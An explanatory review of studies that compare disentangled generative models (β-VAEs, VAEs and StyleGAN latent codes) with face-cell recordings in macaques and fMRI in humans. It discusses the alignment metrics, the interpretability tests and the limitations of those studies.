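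In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute the claim that it "cracked the code" of face recognition. They point out that neuroscientists had long proposed that many cells represent a face jointly, and they call the rival idea of one cell per person a straw man. They question how new the finding was, not whether the cells follow axes.

The axes need not correspond to attributes that people can name. A group of cells could represent every face accurately even if each cell responded to its own mixture of age, smile and face width, just as rotated coordinates can describe the same latent codes. Explaining one cell's responses typically took about six dimensions of the kind of face space Chang and Tsao used, though in other coordinates each cell might match a single dimension.

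### Matching single units to single neurons

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues looked for such coordinates with a β-VAE, which limits the information in its code more strictly than an ordinary VAE does. They reused recordings of 159 AM neurons from two macaques that had viewed 2,100 greyscale portraits, all showing faces from the front without beards or strong expressions. They trained the model on mirror images of these portraits, without labels or neural data.

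Their *alignment* score is the completeness score that Wu and colleagues used for StyleGAN's latent spaces, with neurons in place of attributes. For each neuron, they predicted its firing rate from a weighted sum of the model's units, then scored how much the prediction relied on a single unit. With ten units, a neuron that depends on only one of them scores 1, and a neuron that depends equally on two scores 0.70. The overall score gives more weight to neurons with larger regression weights. Neurons that the model cannot predict at all do not lower the score, so a high score may describe only some of the neurons.

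Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs, using 40 values of β and ten random starts for each, and kept the 51 most disentangled models. To choose them without labels, they measured how closely each model's units matched those of models trained with the same β from other random starts. This is one way to address the problem Locatello and colleagues raised of telling a good run from a bad one, but it assumes that well-disentangled models converge on the same units.

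The selected β-VAEs had higher alignment than every alternative. The alternatives included an ordinary VAE, a plain autoencoder and a classifier, all trained on the same portraits, as well as principal and independent components of the pixels. They also included VGG-Face, a recognition network trained on nearly a million other photographs, and an *active appearance model*, which describes faces by hand-placed landmarks and texture. The ordinary VAE is the most informative comparison because it differs from the β-VAE mainly in the strength of its information penalty. Equally sparse random codes also scored lower, so having few active units does not fully explain the β-VAE's score.

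To see how high a score to expect, the researchers also compared small groups of the 159 real neurons with the full set. These groups scored below 1 because several neurons respond to similar features. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ significantly from the scores of these groups.

A model can align well with neurons without capturing most of what they respond to. The full active appearance model explained more of the neural activity than the β-VAE did. A single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much as all 50 active appearance dimensions for only about 10% of the neurons, or roughly 16 cells. The evidence for a one-to-one match therefore comes mainly from a minority of the cells.

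### Mixed neurons and the correlation of 0.96

Higgins and colleagues tested whether the alignment would be as high for any neurons that carried the same information. They replaced the 159 neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted average of all the real responses, and alignment fell almost to the level of the random codes. The β-VAE's units therefore match individual neurons better than they match arbitrary combinations of them. A measure of total information could easily fail to show this difference, because mixing responses doesn't necessarily destroy the information in them.

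The control is somewhat extreme, however, because all the weights in the averages were positive, which made the artificial neurons resemble one another. Even if the real neurons had responded independently, any two mixtures would have correlated at about $2/\pi = 0.64$. A random rotation, which would mix the neurons but keep independent responses independent, would be a fairer test of whether the original axes are special.

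Across all 400 models, disentanglement and alignment correlated at 0.96. β itself could explain part of this, because a high β leaves fewer active units, which may make it easier both for models to match each other and for one unit to dominate a prediction. But the relationship also held among models with the same β, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The correlation is precise because there were many models, but all were compared with the same neurons from two monkeys, so it gives little information about how much the result would vary between animals.

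The researchers also reconstructed 62 portraits left out of the β-VAE's training. They paired each of 12 units with one neuron, estimated the unit's value from that neuron alone, and gave the 12 values to the decoder. In rankings by 300 people, the resulting pictures did about as well as those from an ordinary VAE, which needed 27 neurons, and better than those from a plain autoencoder, which needed 30. A match between single units and single neurons can thus make a small number of cells more useful, even though the β-VAE was worse than the other models at reconstructing faces from its own code.

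### How interpretable the units are

Higgins and colleagues describe the units as largely meaningful to people. To test this, they showed another 300 people how each of 11 units changed two faces and asked them to choose from 16 descriptions or "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular description, compared with 11.8% expected by chance.

People agreed far more than chance would predict, but on average about two thirds of them did not choose the most popular description. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest unit to 10.9% for the least clear, which is no better than chance. It exceeded 30% for six of the 11 units. The choice of options may also have raised agreement, because six pilot participants had chosen them from a longer list as the best fits for these same units.

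Some of the disagreement was only about wording, such as "face length" versus "face shape". Other splits suggest entanglement. When people disagreed about whether a unit changed gender or hair length, or age or hair density, they may have been describing different parts of a mixed change. "Interpretable" here means that people can often say roughly what a unit does, even if it doesn't correspond to one agreed attribute.

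### One set of faces for the model and the monkeys

Training the models and recording the neurons with almost the same portraits makes the match between them harder to interpret. If wide faces in this collection also tended to have short hair, a model could combine the two features in one unit, and a neuron that responded to either would seem to match that unit. Flipping the portraits does not remove such correlations. The monkeys also had not learned to process faces from these 2,100 pictures, so the model's training differed greatly from theirs.

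The shared portraits cannot explain why the β-VAE did better than the ordinary VAE, since both trained on them, but they could have given the β-VAE an advantage over VGG-Face. The broad pattern of results also held for the 62 new portraits, though these came from the same collections. The small training set also limited the β-VAE, since Higgins and colleagues found at least twice as many disentangled dimensions when they trained on a more suitable set of faces.

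A stronger test would train the model on one collection of face photographs and record how face cells in new animals respond to a different collection. No direct replication of this kind appears to exist as of December 2026.

### Disentangled codes and human brain scans

In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) extended the comparison to people. They trained 480 VAEs on CelebA and chose the most disentangled one, which had 24 numbers in its code. They labelled 16 of these numbers themselves, with names such as smile, skin tone, head rotation and lighting. The other eight were mixed or had no clear meaning.

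The brain scans came from *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks*. Four people had each viewed about 8,000 faces once, and another 20 faces 40 to 60 times. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. For every voxel, Soulos and Isik fitted a weighted sum of the 24 numbers to predict its response, then tested the predictions on the 20 repeated faces.

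In two face-selective regions, the disentangled VAE predicted activity about as well as an ordinary VAE, and both did better than VGG-Face in the group as a whole. The VAEs' similar results are unsurprising, because a weighted sum can undo a rotation of the code and their codes were closely related (a correlation of 0.92 after the best linear matching). The scans therefore provide no evidence that the brain uses the disentangled coordinates rather than some rotation of them.

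Separate coordinates made the results easier to interpret. Lighting and image tone predicted activity in the occipital face area, an earlier region, while smile, skin tone and background predicted activity in the fusiform face area. When the researchers tried to identify the 20 faces from the scans, the eight coordinates they considered relevant to identity worked almost as well as all 24.

None of the numbers seemed to capture fine features such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose, although earlier research had found responses to these in monkeys' face patches. Soulos and Isik could not tell whether the model or the dataset was responsible. Compression is a plausible reason, since moving an eye slightly changes few pixels and a short code can store little detail. However, Higgins and colleagues' model, trained on closely matched frontal portraits, apparently did capture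 something about the eyes, since some people described one of its units as eye distance and others as eye size.

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports an experiment in which researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of macaques. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mainly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations of them. A code made of broad changes to the whole face could therefore miss much of what drives these cells.

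### StyleGAN codes and the macaque brain

Neither study tested a GAN. Dado, Papale and colleagues (2024), in *Brain2GAN*, generated 4,100 faces with StyleGAN3 and showed them to a macaque with electrodes at 960 sites in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V4 (an intermediate area) and IT. Each electrode recorded the combined activity of several neurons. Because the researchers had generated the faces, they knew the exact codes and did not need to estimate them by inversion.

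They predicted the activity at each site from a weighted sum of the numbers in Z or W. W gave clearly better predictions than Z, and also did better than the picture descriptions from CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. Since the mapping network adds no information, W's advantage must come from how it arranges what Z already contains. This fits the evidence from path lengths and attribute boundaries that faces vary along straighter lines in W than in Z.

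The result does not show that single coordinates of W match single neurons. Dado and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises only the length of the weight vector, so rotating W would not change any prediction. In contrast, Higgins and colleagues' alignment score depends on the choice of coordinates.

It is also unclear how specific the match is to late, abstract stages of vision. The table gives the average correlation between the brain activity predicted from W and the recorded activity, for faces and for a related generator's pictures of many kinds of objects.

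| Pictures | V1 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Many kinds of object | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

For faces, W predicted activity equally well in IT and in V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges. This may be because the generated faces are aligned, so a change of hairstyle or pose moves edges in predictable places. Dado and colleagues also compared W with layers of a face-recognition network. The sites where W was the best predictor were mostly in IT, but the recognition network generally predicted activity better, so learning to generate faces gave no overall advantage.

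The researchers also worked in the other direction, estimating W from the brain activity and giving the result to the generator. The portraits resembled the originals in age, pose, hair, smile and glasses, and the estimates were always closer to the originals than randomly generated faces were. This resemblance is some evidence about the brain, but the portraits' realism is not, because the generator turns most codes into convincing faces. Dado and colleagues also morphed one reconstructed face into another by interpolating between the estimated codes. Interpolating between the brain responses first would give the same faces, but only because the conversion from activity to code is linear. The smooth morph therefore does not show that the brain interpolates between faces.

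Nearly all of these results come from one animal. Data from a second macaque gave the same ranking of W, Z and CLIP, but that animal's electrodes did not reach IT. Dado and colleagues also used no real photographs, so every face was one that StyleGAN could produce.

### Axes that change within a fraction of a second

A unit in a β-VAE has the same role whenever the model receives a face, but a face cell's tuning can change while the cell is responding. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from two face patches in three macaques and calculated each cell's preferred axis in windows of 20 milliseconds. At first, a cell's axis was much the same for faces and other objects, which helped to distinguish faces from everything else. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axis for faces changed. It clearly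 reversed along the main dimensions in 62% of cells in the middle patch and 57% in AM, and the cells began to respond to finer differences between faces. A decoder fitted to the early responses failed completely on the later ones.

Higgins and colleagues counted all the spikes between 50 and 350 milliseconds, across both periods. Most of that window falls after the switch, so the alignment they reported probably reflects mainly the later code. AM cells also begin to use a different axis for familiar faces after about 105 milliseconds, as She and colleagues found. A model with one fixed set of units can at best describe part of this behaviour.

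The names given to single neurons may also be misleading. Higgins and colleagues describe one neuron that is sensitive to gender and another that responds to smiles, but they tested these cells only with frontal portraits. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little or no shared meaning, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that parts of ordinary objects can activate face cells, and that these parts may not be easy for people to interpret. A "smile neuron" might respond to a curve or a patch of contrast that happens to accompany smiles in portraits.

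### A shared form of code is not a shared way of learning

Higgins and colleagues suggest that the visual system may learn by optimising a disentangling objective like the β-VAE's. Their results show that this is possible, because a model can develop units resembling some face cells without labels. But different ways of learning can produce the same form of code, so the resemblance does not establish that the brain learns this way.

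*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) describes another route to one attribute per neuron, based on two constraints: firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. Suppose age and smile vary independently between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents one of them needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from going negative. If two neurons instead represent $(a+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-s)/\sqrt{2}$, their signals vary just as much on average but can fall to −1.41, so each needs a baseline of 1.41. Mixing the attributes therefore raises the average total rate from 2 to 2.83. Saving energy thus favours separating the attributes, even without the encoder noise that favours separate coordinates in a VAE.

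A network's architecture can also matter more than its objective. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) compared VAEs with neurons in a part of the macaque brain that processes motion. Raising β did not improve alignment with these neurons, while a different architecture aligned well even with β at 0.01. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect matches between very different systems. It proves that if two networks are small enough for a sufficiently hard task, and adjacent layers of one match those of the other up to a linear transformation, then their single units must also match.

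*Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared units across four image networks, including DINOv2, which learns without labels. The more consistently a unit responded to one kind of image, the more closely it tended to match some unit in another network. The same tendency appeared between the IT neurons of two macaques, though the pictures were natural images, not specifically faces. Since networks with different training objectives can develop matching units, a match between a face model and a neuron does not show which objective, if any, the brain follows.
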